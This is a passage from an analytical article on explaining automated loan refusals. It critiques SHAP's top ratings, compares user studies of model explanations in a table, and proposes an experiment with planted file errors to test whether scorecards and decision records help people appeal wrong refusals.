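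The top marks for SHAP are hard to accept. They apply only to exact calculations, but even an exact calculation can attribute a decision to late payments when these weren't among the network's inputs. The marks are also relative to the other methods on the list, and the researchers warn that a high total doesn't prove legal compliance. A bank that chose SHAP because of this table would still need to test the letters on customers.

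### The missing comparison

The expert studies collected judgments about explanations and didn't measure anyone's performance with them. The experiments did measure outcomes, but different ones.

| Study | Trust or fairness | Comprehension | Error detection | Successful reversal | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yurrita and colleagues | Yes | Only whether the information seemed understandable | No | No | Explanation or none |
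| Dublin court study | Yes | None reported | None reported | No, only the intention to appeal | Two explanations or none |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Confidence in the model | Yes | Yes | No | Visible or hidden weights |

None of these studies compared a readable model with an after-the-fact explanation of an opaque one, and none tested a decision record. The apartment experiments came closest to this comparison, but the groups that couldn't see the model's workings got no explanation.

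It wouldn't be difficult to test this directly. Researchers could give volunteers fictional loan refusals, put a wrong debt figure in half the files and pay them for correctly deciding whether to appeal. One group would get a scorecard, and the other a neural network with an after-the-fact explanation. Half of each group would also see the decision record. Half of all participants would send their appeals to a reviewer who could approve the loan, and the rest would use a form that only reruns the model.

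That makes eight groups, but to test each feature, the researchers need only compare everyone who has it with everyone who doesn't. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 60% in the share of wrong refusals that are reversed, they would need about 385 people with faulty files on each side of the comparison, or 770 in all. Another 770 people would have correct files, bringing the total to about 1,540, well under half the number who estimated apartment prices.

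The researchers should plant a second kind of error in some files, where the record is correct but the model penalizes a pay raise. The decision record ought to help most with the wrong debt figure, and the scorecard with the faulty rule. If the scorecard made no difference even with the faulty rule, the case for readable models would have to depend on their usefulness to engineers and auditors.
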